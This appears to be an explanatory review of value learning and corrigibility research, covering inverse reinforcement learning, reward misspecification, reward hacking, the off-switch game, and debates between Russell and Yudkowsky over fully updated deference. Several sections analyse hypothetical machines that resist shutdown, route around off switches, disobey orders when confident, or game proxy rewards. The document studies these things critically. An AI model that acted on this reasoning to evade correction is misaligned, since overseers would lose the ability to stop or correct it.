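1. Anyone who has a pair that explains the behaviour can work out the behaviour by applying the planner to the reward. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
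2. Some useless pairs are barely more complicated than the behaviour. In one, the reward is always zero and the planner ignores it and outputs what the person does. In another, the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
3. These useless pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations available.
4. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward takes only a few extra symbols. Even the correct pair therefore has a counterpart that is about as simple and has exactly the opposite reward.

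The argument depends on using a programming language in which these operations are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that any pair people would find reasonable is much more complicated than the useless ones. Such a pair would have to specify, for example, how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay, and why this bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, and people sometimes change their minds about their own choices.

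Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem remains when computing time is taken into account. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated would exclude the useless pairs above, but it would probably still allow others that divide the behaviour arbitrarily between the two.

A more promising reply is to use other kinds of data, such as how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls a bet from Bob, who has been betting with great confidence. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe that his confidence is justified. Her reasoning would show that she wants the money if she works out her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, or that she wants Bob to win if she works them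 out from his manner and calls when they are bad. But this assumes that the observer knows what each part of her reasoning stands for, which is much harder to work out for a brain than for labelled computer code. An observer could also watch her play when she knows Bob's cards, but would again have to assume a lot about how people behave.

The other main reply is to build in assumptions about human psychology. People often agree in their judgements of what others want and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions not learned from observation alone, and they recommend finding a minimal set of these to build into machines. Some researchers have inferred people's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. Others have started with a model of a nearly rational planner and adjusted it to fit the data.

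Assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want would rule out the hypothesis that Maya hates tea, but not a reward of 1 for whatever a person does, under which nobody ever makes a mistake. The result therefore shows that a machine cannot learn values without any assumptions, but it leaves open how much a useful system must assume about human psychology.

A wrong inference about what someone wants could also make manipulation look like help. Suppose a machine can use advertising or drugs to make someone pursue a goal that is easy to satisfy. The person's behaviour fits equally well whether they now want that goal or the machine has overridden what they want. Even a machine that assigns a low probability to the first explanation may act on it if the potential reward is large enough.

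### What if the model of the person is slightly wrong?

In practice, developers choose a model of human behaviour and hope that it is close enough. Skalse and Abate studied the three most common ones. *Optimality* assumes that people always take a best action. *Boltzmann rationality* assumes that they choose better actions more often, with

$$P(a\mid s)\propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\beta$ sets how reliably people choose well. At $\beta=1$, an action worth 1 more than its only alternative has a probability of 73%. *Maximal causal entropy* assumes that people maximise their return plus a bonus for varying their actions.

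Real mistakes are often systematic. Suppose a man who wants to stop smoking lights a cigarette on 80 evenings out of 100. With $\beta=1$, the Boltzmann model infers that smoking is worth about 1.4 more to him than abstaining. Observing him for 1,000 evenings at the same rate would only reduce the uncertainty around this wrong estimate.

Skalse and Abate worked out which errors in the model of human behavior still produce an inferred reward with the same best policies as the true reward, and which errors preserve the ranking of all policies.

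| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None; the ranking is out of reach even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest | Only a wrong value of $\beta$ |
| Maximal causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on variety |

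The Boltzmann model isn't robust to the smoker's behavior because the action he takes most often isn't his best one. None of the models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of what actions do. In 2022 Skalse and Abate still expected that slight errors of these kinds would do only slight damage.

They then tested that expectation mathematically. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a distance between reward functions that runs from 0, when both rank all policies alike, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. Let $f$ be the assumed model of the person and $g$ the way the person really acts. The assumed model is $\varepsilon$-robust to the error if it meets four conditions:

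- If the person acts on one reward function and the assumed model attributes the same behaviour to another, the two are at most $\varepsilon$ apart. This is the core of the definition.
- If the assumed model gives the same behaviour for two reward functions, those two are also at most $\varepsilon$ apart. This excludes models that get the right answer only because the person's errors happen to avoid their blind spots.
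- Everything the person might do is possible under the assumed model. Otherwise the algorithm may meet behaviour that no reward function can explain.
- The two models differ for at least one reward function, since otherwise there is no error to tolerate.

They proved that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, none of the three standard models is $\varepsilon$-robust for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.5. The same is true if the developer is at all wrong about the effects of actions. Estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so developers can't expect to get this number exactly right.

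The man at the gym shows why the theorem holds, but also how extreme its cases can be. Potential shaping could reverse his decision with rewards of about 20 when the discount factors were 0.9 and 0.8, but it needs rewards of about 800 when they are 0.9 and 0.899, even though the original choice was between 1.8 and 1. A developer with good reason to exclude such huge, nearly cancelling rewards might recover a useful guarantee. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards could help, but warn that the restricted set must still contain the true one.

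Another of their theorems concerns small errors in the observed behaviour. Someone who slightly prefers tea to coffee acts almost the same as someone who slightly prefers coffee. In the Boltzmann model with $\beta=1$, if the two drinks differ in value by 0.01, the first person chooses tea 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%. A tiny error in the recorded frequencies can therefore reverse the inferred preference. Setting a minimum size for rewards doesn't help, because potential shaping can make the numbers large without making the choice matter more. This is less worrying than the result about discounting, because a person who is nearly indifferent loses little if the machine gets their preference wrong.

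These theorems describe the worst case and don't show how often real people and algorithms come near it. Skalse and Abate conclude that developers should use inverse reinforcement learning cautiously, examine the rewards it produces and combine it with other sources of data.

### Why a small error can cause a large loss

A reward function that is right almost everywhere can still lead a machine to choose very bad actions. *Regret* is the difference between the true return of the best available policy and that of the policy being judged. Suppose an assistant can take 1,000 different actions with true values between −1 and 1, and the best is worth 0.9. The learned reward is exactly right for 999 of them but assigns 1 to an action that is truly worth −1. If the test data contain every action equally often, the average error is only 0.002. The assistant still picks the overrated action every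 time, so its regret is 1.9 out of a possible 2.

A low enough average error would prevent this if every action appeared often enough in the test data. If the average error is $e$ and every action makes up at least a fraction $d$ of the test data, the regret for a single decision is at most $e/d$. With 1,000 equally common actions, the average error must be below 0.0001 to guarantee a regret below 0.1. If some action never appears in the data, no average error is small enough to guarantee low regret. Human behaviour covers actions poorly because people seldom do the things they most want to avoid.

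The distance that Skalse and Abate use does limit regret. As they explain, if the learned reward $R_2$ rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as highly as policy $\pi_1$, then switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ loses at most

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\;\le\; U\left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right)d(R_1,R_2),$$

where $J_1$ is the expected return under the true reward $R_1$, $d$ is the distance and $U$ is a constant. *STARC* (2023), which introduced this kind of distance, also proved a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so a small distance is necessary as well as sufficient. But developers can't calculate it without knowing the true reward. What they can measure is the error on their data, which may be small when the distance is large.

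*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a geometric explanation of how optimising a learned reward can first raise the true return and then lower it. A policy's return depends on how often it takes each action in each state, and the achievable combinations of these frequencies form a solid with flat faces. If the learned and true rewards point in roughly the same direction, moving towards a higher learned reward initially raises the true return too. Once the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face to keep raising the learned reward, and this may lower the true return.

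*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses this kind of breakdown to define reward hacking. Reward hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward in the situations that a reference policy, such as an imitator, encounters, but optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the reference policy had. The paper proposes penalising changes in how often the system visits each state and takes each action, as measured by the $\chi^2$ divergence. If the new policy always reaches a situation that the reference policy reaches one time in a thousand, the $\chi^2$ divergence is 999, while the KL divergence is only 6.9 nats.

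The penalty can be weaker if the proxy correlates more closely with the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the penalty's strength as the proxy's standard deviation times $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $r$ is that correlation. The square root is 0.44 for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.14 for 0.99. In the experiments in *Correlated Proxies*, penalising changes in visits improved the true reward in every environment. Penalising only changes in the choice of action was hard to tune in some environments. The guarantee requires developers to estimate the proxy's correlation with a reward they can't observe.

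### Treating a written reward as evidence

A developer who writes a reward function also gives evidence about what people want. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, proposes that a machine should interpret a written reward in light of the situations the reward's designer had in mind. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences* (2018), Hadfield-Menell describes a designer who imagines a robot moving over grass and gravel towards gold. The designer rewards the robot for reaching the gold and for staying off the grass unless a shortcut is worth it. The robot then meets a kind of ground the designer never thought of.

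Suppose the new ground is lava. The written reward doesn't mention lava, so a robot that maximises it literally treats lava as harmless and drives across. Inverse reward design instead assumes that the designer chose the written weights $\tilde w$ because they led to good behaviour in the training environment $\tilde M$. If $w^*$ are the true weights, the probability of writing $\tilde w$ is

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\mid \xi\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\right]\right).$$

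The expectation is the true value of what the robot would do in training if it followed the written weights, and $\beta$ sets how good the designer is at choosing those weights. The robot uses this formula to update its prior over the true weights.

The written reward is strong evidence about grass. If crossing grass were far worse than the designer wrote, the robot would have taken harmful shortcuts in training, and the designer would probably have chosen other weights. Training included no lava, so the true weight on lava did not affect how well any written reward worked during training. The written reward therefore leaves the robot's prior beliefs about lava unchanged.

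The robot's next action depends on that prior. Suppose the prior gives equal probability to lava having a reward of 0 or −100, and going round has a reward of −2. Crossing has an expected reward of −50, so the robot goes round. But if the prior gives equal probability to +10 and −10, the expected reward of crossing is 0, which is better than the detour's −2, so the robot drives across. To be safe with a prior like that, the robot also needs a cautious decision rule, such as choosing the route whose worst plausible outcome is least bad.

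The same method could help the robot that dumps dirt and collects it again, if its designer had only pictured rooms where it couldn't empty its bin. The reward for collecting dirt would then not be evidence that dumping was acceptable. However, the robot must represent dumping, or lava, as different from what it met in training. If its sensors classify lava as gravel, it will be wrongly confident. It must also know which environment the designer had in mind and, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes, have a prior over true rewards and a feasible way to update it.

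### Applying inverse methods to language models

Developers who train language models on human ratings face many of the same problems. In the method Toussaint describes, people compare two outputs, and an algorithm fits a reward function by assuming that they prefer the first with probability $e^{r_1}/(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the outputs' rewards. This is the Boltzmann model applied to two options. If raters systematically prefer flattery to accuracy, the algorithm will infer that they value flattery more, as it did with the smoker's cigarettes.

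A learned reward's accuracy, the share of comparisons it gets right, is also a poor predictor of how well it will work in training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) compares a reward that ranks every pair of answers correctly with one that gets nearly all pairs wrong except those containing a particular good answer. If there are ten possible answers and that one is the best, the inaccurate reward gets only 9 of the 45 pairs right, or 20%. Training with the perfectly accurate reward can still raise the true reward much more slowly than training with the inaccurate one. This can happen if the accurate reward gives almost identical scores to the answers the model is likely to produce, which leaves training little basis for favoring one over another.

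Some researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to find out what a trained language model learned to pursue. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) used reinforcement learning to make models of two sizes less toxic, then tried to recover the reward by separating toxic from non-toxic outputs. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) focus on pairs of outputs that the recovered reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, because these pairs are the most informative. They report that the resulting rewards capture what the model learned more accurately than rewards from standard methods, and work better for retraining a model. *IR$^3$* (2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning to detect and reduce reward hacking.

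Such an audit has advantages over watching people. Researchers can ask the model any question as often as they like, and in experiments they can compare the answer with the reward they used. But Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to language models too. A model that fails to do something may lack the goal or the ability, and its outputs alone don't show which.

*GRACE* (2025) uses a language model to write the inferred reward as code, then improves the code by evolutionary search. In BabyAI, a set of simple grid worlds with written instructions, the inferred rewards reached 100% accuracy on all 20 tasks, both with a separate reward for each task and with one general reward that took the instruction as an input. They also reached 100% accuracy on tasks such as pausing a stopwatch and setting a timer in AndroidControl, a collection of recorded phone use.

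These goals are short and unambiguous, so the results are little evidence of whether a machine could infer what someone wants from their career or their government. A clear benefit of writing a reward as code is that a person can read it before a machine maximises it. The language model may also supply some of the assumptions about people that Armstrong and Mindermann found missing from behaviour, because human writing is full of judgements about what others want and where they go wrong. It will repeat any mistakes it learned from that writing, and it is unknown how well its assumptions hold when a person's aims are unusual or in conflict.

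## Why would a machine unsure of its goal accept being switched off?

In an assistance game, a machine goes on inferring what a person wants while it works. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined it as a game between a human and a robot who always receive the same reward,

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta),$$

where $s$ is the state, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the two players' actions, and $\theta$ is a parameter that describes what the human wants. At the start, chance draws $\theta$ from a prior that both players know, but only the human sees the result. At every step, both players observe the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. The robot never sees its reward, so it has to work out $\theta$ from the human's behaviour.

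Such a machine has a fixed objective, though people sometimes loosely say it has none. The parameter $\theta$ stays the same throughout the game, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that the robot always has "the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human". Only its estimate of that reward changes. Unlike the dumping robot, it allows that its current estimate may be wrong.

Sharing a reward also gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In an example adapted from the paper, a woman makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A staple is worth 0.51 to her and a paperclip 0.49. If she considers only her own two items, she makes two staples. The robot concludes that she prefers staples but can't tell by how much. If it started out treating every preference as equally likely, it now estimates that a staple is worth 0.75 to her on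 average, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own items, but the robot concludes that she values the two equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the problem of shutdown to one decision. A robot is considering an action that is worth $U$ to a person. She knows $U$ and the robot doesn't. It has three options:

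- It can bypass the off switch and act, which yields $U$.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which yields $U$, or switches it off, which yields 0.

A rational person allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative, so waiting yields whichever is larger, $U$ or 0. That is never less than $U$ and never less than 0, so the same holds on average:

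$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

Waiting is strictly better than both alternatives if the robot gives some probability to $U$ being positive and some to its being negative.

Suppose a household robot is considering throwing out a pile of old papers. It estimates a 0.7 probability that this is worth +10 to the owner and a 0.3 probability that it is worth −15 because she needs the papers. Acting at once yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5 on average. Waiting so that she can switch it off first yields 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The robot loses nothing by leaving the off switch working, because she uses it only when throwing out the papers would have been a mistake.

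This works because her decision gives the robot information. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, whatever the papers were worth, waiting would yield only half of 2.5. In the off-switch game, an order matters only as evidence about $U$. Thorstad also treats human interference as a credible signal, but he thinks an order can matter beyond that, because a machine that cares about respecting human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent between obeying an order and evading it, even if everything else turns out the same.

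Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also calculated how strong the incentive to wait is. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, waiting beats the better of the other two options by

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, $\pi'$ is how fast that probability rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The last term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. If the person is rational and $U$ has a mean of 1, the incentive is about 0.08 for a standard deviation of 1 and about 0.40 for a standard deviation of 2.

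Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty about its goal matches the evidence it has, so designers can't improve it by making it as unsure as possible. Extra uncertainty strengthens its incentive to wait for a human's decision but makes it worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### When the person makes mistakes

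Suppose the owner of the papers makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whatever is at stake. Waiting then yields

$$0.7 \times 10\,(1-e) - 0.3 \times 15\,e = 7 - 11.5e.$$

This falls below the 2.5 from acting at once when $e$ is above about 39%, so the robot defers when her error rate is lower than that. But if it becomes 99% sure that she doesn't need the papers, acting now yields 9.75 and waiting yields $9.9 - 10.05e$. It then stops deferring when her error rate is above about 1.5%, so it would bypass her even if she were right 98% of the time.

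Assuming that people err at a constant rate may be too pessimistic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which people err mostly when little is at stake, which gives the robot more reason to defer. Even so, the robot stops deferring if it is confident enough and the person is unreliable enough. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. Few people would object to that, but the same calculation could lead a very capable machine to stop adults from switching it off.

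In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives a series of orders and infers from them what the person wants. They proved that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise it serves her better by sometimes disobeying. As its estimate of her wishes becomes more accurate, it comes to obey only the orders that are best for her. The less rational she is, the more she eventually benefits from its disobedience, but the longer the robot takes to learn what she wants. The benefit of disobedience depends on the robot being able to tell a bad order from a good one that it doesn't understand.

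### Errors in the machine's model

To see how a robot can fail to understand an order, suppose it controls a heater with settings of 18, 20 and 22 degrees. It assumes that the owner's reward is the temperature multiplied by an unknown weight. A positive weight makes 22 best, a negative weight makes 18 best, and a weight of zero makes all three equally good. When she asks for 20, the robot treats the order as a slip and picks another setting, because although it is unsure of the weight, no weight would make her prefer 20 to both of the others.

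In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model omitted features the person cared about obeyed too little, and could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that obeyed blindly. They therefore recommend giving robots models with too many features rather than too few.

They also proposed a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their experiment. After each order, it finds the weights that make that single order most probable and checks whether it would have chosen the same action under those weights. With a good model it almost always would, because the weights have to fit only one order. If the robot often fails this check, something is probably missing from the model, and the robot keeps obeying. The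 heater robot would fail every time the owner asked for 20.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that a robot can pass this test and still be badly wrong. Suppose its software records two actions, one good and one bad, under the same label. The person always chooses the good action, and the robot predicts the label perfectly. After the trial period, the robot always performs the bad action under that label. If the good action was shutting down, the robot could ignore shutdown orders forever.

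Carey's main counterexample involves a sign error. A machine can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky path is worth either 2 or −50. With probability 0.1, a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus. The machine then calculates the risky path's value as $2 + 52\theta$, which is either 2 or 54, so it takes that path whatever the person orders. The sign error coincides with $\theta = 1$ in 5% of cases, and losing 50 in those cases lowers the average result by 2.5. The other cases can't make up for this because no outcome is worth more than 2, so the person would do better not to use the machine.

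Adding an off switch partway along the risky path doesn't help. The faulty machine is still unsure whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1, but it expects to gain by continuing in either case, so nothing it could learn from a shutdown order would change its decision. The off-switch theorem requires the machine to give some probability to the action being harmful, and uncertainty about other things isn't enough.

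One repair Carey then considered is to hard-code the machine to stop when told. The person can then order the safe path and shut the machine down if it takes the risky one. This yields 1 when the machine works and 0 when it doesn't, an average of 0.9. But if there is a route that avoids the place where the switch works, the faulty machine takes it. Another repair is to offer the machine a large reward for shutting down, but then a working machine also shuts down and does nothing useful.

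A subtler fix gives the machine, when it shuts down, the reward it expected from continuing to run. This works if avoiding the switch would reduce the machine's expected reward at all, but fails if avoiding it would bring even a tiny gain, for example because the machine could reuse the switch's parts.

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) considers making shutdown an AI's primary goal, so that it has no reason to resist. He warns that such a system might destroy the world to shut itself down, or first release other powerful AI systems to make sure it had succeeded.

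Carey concludes that the off switch shouldn't depend on the machine having a correct prior and a correct reward model, because people need the switch most when something like that has gone wrong. He recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify rigorously and that can override the rest of the system. The system must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module. He thinks this is feasible within an assistance game but doesn't show how to do it.

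### Repeated decisions and the price of asking

The off-switch game models a single decision, so it leaves out what the machine could do later. The forum post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, from December 2022, examines this assumption and two others. Suppose the robot with the papers has fifty other chores ahead of it, each worth 1 to the owner on average. If she switches it off when it proposes to throw out the papers, it learns that she wants to keep them but has no reason to think the other chores are unwelcome. It therefore expects to gain 50 for her by ignoring the switch and waiting for the next chore.

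The post's remedy is to let her reject a proposal without switching the robot off. If she still chooses the switch, the robot can infer that she expects nothing useful from it in future. But this inference depends on her being good at judging everything the robot might do over the remaining chores, which is much harder than judging one pile of papers. If the robot allows for this, it will trust her judgment less about long plans than about single actions.

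The robot could instead ask about one small step at a time. Each question would be easier, but there would be many more of them, and answering takes effort. If the effort of each answer reduces the value to the owner by $c$, waiting in the original example yields $7 - c$, so the robot asks unless $c$ is above 4.5. If it is 99% sure about the papers, it stops asking once $c$ is above 0.15. A commenter on the post doubted that small steps are always easy to judge. For example, someone asked to approve individual bits sent over the internet would have no idea what they were approving.

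The post argues that these failures may be fairly mild, because a robot that ignores the switch usually pauses or looks for more information instead of doing what she has just rejected. This is plausible if the robot's model of her is sound, but Carey's faulty machine goes straight on to the outcome worth −50. The same commenter made the related point that human irrationality does little damage if the machine knows exactly how people go wrong, and that the serious problems come from a mistaken model of people or a mistaken prior over their values.

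### When nothing is left to learn

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about $U$ only from the person's decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might gain by disabling the switch, learning what it needed and then deciding for itself. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), develops this into a general objection to relying on uncertainty to make a machine accept being switched off.

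Suppose a machine thinks people have one of three goals, each equally likely. Achieving the right goal is worth 1 and achieving either of the others is worth 0. If people switch the machine off and carry on alone, the result is worth 0.6. Acting on a guess is worth only 1/3 on average, so the machine prefers being switched off to guessing. But it could also block the switch, study people until it knows their goal, and then achieve it, which is worth 1. Even if it identified the goal correctly only 70% of the time, blocking the switch would be worth 0.7 on average, still more than shutdown. The machine therefore has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still very unsure, because it expects to know more later.

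Making the machine permanently uncertain doesn't help. If it couldn't learn about people's goals from any observation, it couldn't learn about them from a shutdown order either. It would maximise its average over the three goals as if that average were a fixed reward.

An obvious reply is that the machine in this example does no harm. If it finds the right goal, people get 1 instead of 0.6, and if they value staying in charge, the right goal includes that. Stuart Russell made a version of this reply in an exchange with Yudkowsky, reported in the Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). The blog's example was a machine that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. It asks for their favourite colour, learns that it is red, and resists shutdown in order to make red paperclips.

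Russell answered that a machine could become certain of something so wrong only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. With a sensible prior, it would gradually learn what people want, and until then it would be cautious and ask permission. Even if the prior ruled out exactly what people want, the machine might settle on a goal that gave them 99.9% of the possible benefit, which would probably be far more than they could achieve alone.

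Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops investigating when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects that, with any learning rule people now know how to write down, the machine's average estimate at that point would be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. If somebody found a perfect rule, the machine would be safe because it never needed correcting. It still wouldn't let anyone correct it, so a single missing line of code could be fatal. The blog's author concludes that the dispute depends on whether a machine can end up with a wrong model of human values that no evidence would correct.

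Research on inverse reinforcement learning suggests that a machine can be wrong about a person's goal even if its prior includes the true one, because its assumptions about how people act on their goals may be wrong. If a machine has wrongly concluded that a smoker who wants to quit prefers to smoke, and he then tries to switch it off, it may treat the attempt as another mistake on his part.

Skalse and Abate's theorems show that some small errors of this kind can produce a badly wrong reward in the worst case. This undermines Russell's claim that only an extreme prior could make the machine certain of a very bad goal. The theorems don't establish Yudkowsky's much stronger claim that every known rule would end in disaster, because the worst cases may be rare and designers can combine several kinds of evidence. But uncertainty about a reward protects people only from errors the machine's model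 allows for, and an off switch is also supposed to protect them from errors the model leaves out.

### When the machine has private information

So far, the person has known everything relevant about the proposed action. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025), the person and the machine may each know something the other doesn't. The paper proves that their best joint plan can then require the machine to bypass the switch, even if the person is perfectly rational and the machine has exactly the right goal.

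In one example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that is equally likely to suit the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it yields 0:

| Her system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
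|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for permission. If she has version 1.0, running the code yields −1 on average, so she refuses. If she has version 2.0, it yields 2 on average, so she agrees. Always waiting for permission therefore yields an overall average of 1.

The players can do better if the assistant runs old-version code without asking, which yields 1 on average, and waits only when it has new-version code. When the assistant waits, she then knows that it has new-version code and agrees only if she has version 2.0, which yields 2.5 on average. Deferring less raises the overall average to 1.75, because the assistant's decision to wait now gives her information.

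Garber and colleagues proved that the machine never needs to bypass a person who already knows everything it knows. They also found that giving her more information can make the machine defer less. They showed this by changing the example to include versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. When she could see only the first digit of her version number, the best plan was for the assistant always to wait, which yielded 1. When she could see the full number, the best plan yielded 4/3, but the assistant ran one of the two types of code without asking. Giving the machine less information can also make it defer less.

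The assistant could tell her which type of code it has written. She would run the code only when it suited her system, and the average would rise to 2, higher than under either plan. In general, if the machine can communicate everything it has observed, at least one optimal plan has it always defer. But Garber and colleagues show that allowing only limited messages can reduce deference. A powerful machine may have far more relevant information than it can send or a person can absorb, and it may also have reason to interfere with what people observe.

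By definition, the best plan gives the person the highest average payoff, so bypassing her here isn't harmful in itself. Garber and colleagues worry about it because the model's payoffs may leave out some of what she wants. They also don't know how often such cases arise naturally.

### Ranking deference above the task

In all these games, the machine defers only when deferring serves its estimate of what the person wants. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead rewards deference directly and makes it count for more than the task. The machine maximises a weighted sum of five scores:

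1. Deference is worth +1 if the machine waits for approval and −1 if it acts or switches itself off without waiting.
2. Switch access falls below 0 if the machine's action changes the chance that the off switch will work.
3. Truthfulness is worth +1 if every message it sends is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact falls below 0 if its action changes how well it could pursue a range of other goals.
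5. Task reward is what the person gets from the action, and lies between $-B$ and $B$.

The weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ decrease down the list, and the gaps between them must be large enough that lower scores can't outweigh higher ones. For deference, the condition is

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5.$$

In the file example, $B$ is 5, and weights of 23, 13, 12, 11 and 1 can satisfy all of Nayebi's conditions. If the machine acts without approval, it loses 2 × 23 = 46 in deference. It could gain at most 24 + 11 + 10 = 45 from truthfulness, low impact and task reward combined, so it waits. Nayebi proves that the best policy for a single decision always waits for approval, leaves the switch working and sends only true messages, whatever information each player has.

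This removes the incentive to overrule a person who makes mistakes. If the owner of the papers errs 10% of the time and the robot is 99% sure that she doesn't need them, always waiting yields about 8.9 on average, while acting at once would yield 9.75. The owner gives up about 0.9 so that the robot still waits when its confidence is misplaced. The ranking would also make Carey's machine wait despite its sign error, provided that the designers had chosen weights that work for task rewards as large as the mistaken 54. But the robot would ask before every action, and the ranking doesn't account for the effort of answering.

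A machine that always waits can still do harm if the person approves bad actions. Nayebi proves that deference and benefit are logically independent, then adds two assumptions under which a deferring machine does no net harm on average. The person must be vigilant, meaning she switches the machine off whenever the action looks worse than shutdown given what she has seen and been told. Shutdown must also be worth at least 0 on average. Vigilance is hard to guarantee when a machine proposes thousands of actions a day, or actions that nobody fully understands.

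Developers would also have to build or learn the five scores, and any of these could be wrong. For a single decision, Nayebi bounds the probability of a safety failure by a constant times $\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the machine's planning error plus four times the largest error in its estimate of the total score. With the weights above, the constant is about 2.3, so $\varepsilon$ must be below about 0.004 for the bound to guarantee a failure probability below 1%. That is a small error for a total score to which the deference score alone contributes up to 23. The bound also depends on the largest error over every possible situation, while developers can usually measure only the average error in situations they have tested.

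Nayebi extends the theorem to many steps and to machines that create copies of themselves, provided that each copy inherits the same five scores. The extension also requires the discount factor $\gamma$ to be below 0.1. One condition requires a safety margin, which is at most $\alpha_4$, to exceed $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times a sum of weights, and the other conditions make that sum larger than $4.5\alpha_4$. The extension therefore covers only machines for which a reward one step away counts for less than a tenth as much as an immediate one. It excludes machines that plan far ahead, which have the most to gain from avoiding shutdown.

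An attacker could also overwrite the five scores. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide, for every modified machine, whether it will ever violate the safety conditions. The proof uses a machine that misbehaves only if a given program eventually stops running. A procedure that could always predict misbehaviour could therefore also predict whether any program stops, which is known to be impossible. Checking a machine's behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible, but a machine that passes could still misbehave later.

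## Do cooperative learners behave as the theory predicts when they are built?

The off-switch results describe an ideal machine that plans perfectly over everything a person might want. To build a real one, researchers have to approximate the planning and choose a model of how people act. The theory also predicts how such a machine would help with ordinary tasks, and these predictions are easier to test than those about shutdown.

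### What assistance adds to learning a reward first

On the podcast TalkRL, the AI researcher Rohin Shah describes a helpful machine built from two separate modules, one that infers what people want and another that then does it. In an assistance game, a single policy does both, so the machine can act while it is still learning what people want.

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot that has to bake a pie without knowing whether the person wants apple, blueberry or cherry. She is too busy to answer questions yet, but every pie needs dough, so the robot makes the dough first and asks about the filling later. Suppose she will be free in 20 minutes, the dough takes 20 minutes, and filling and baking take 40. A robot that must learn its goal before acting finishes after 80 minutes, while one that makes the dough as it waits finishes after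 60.

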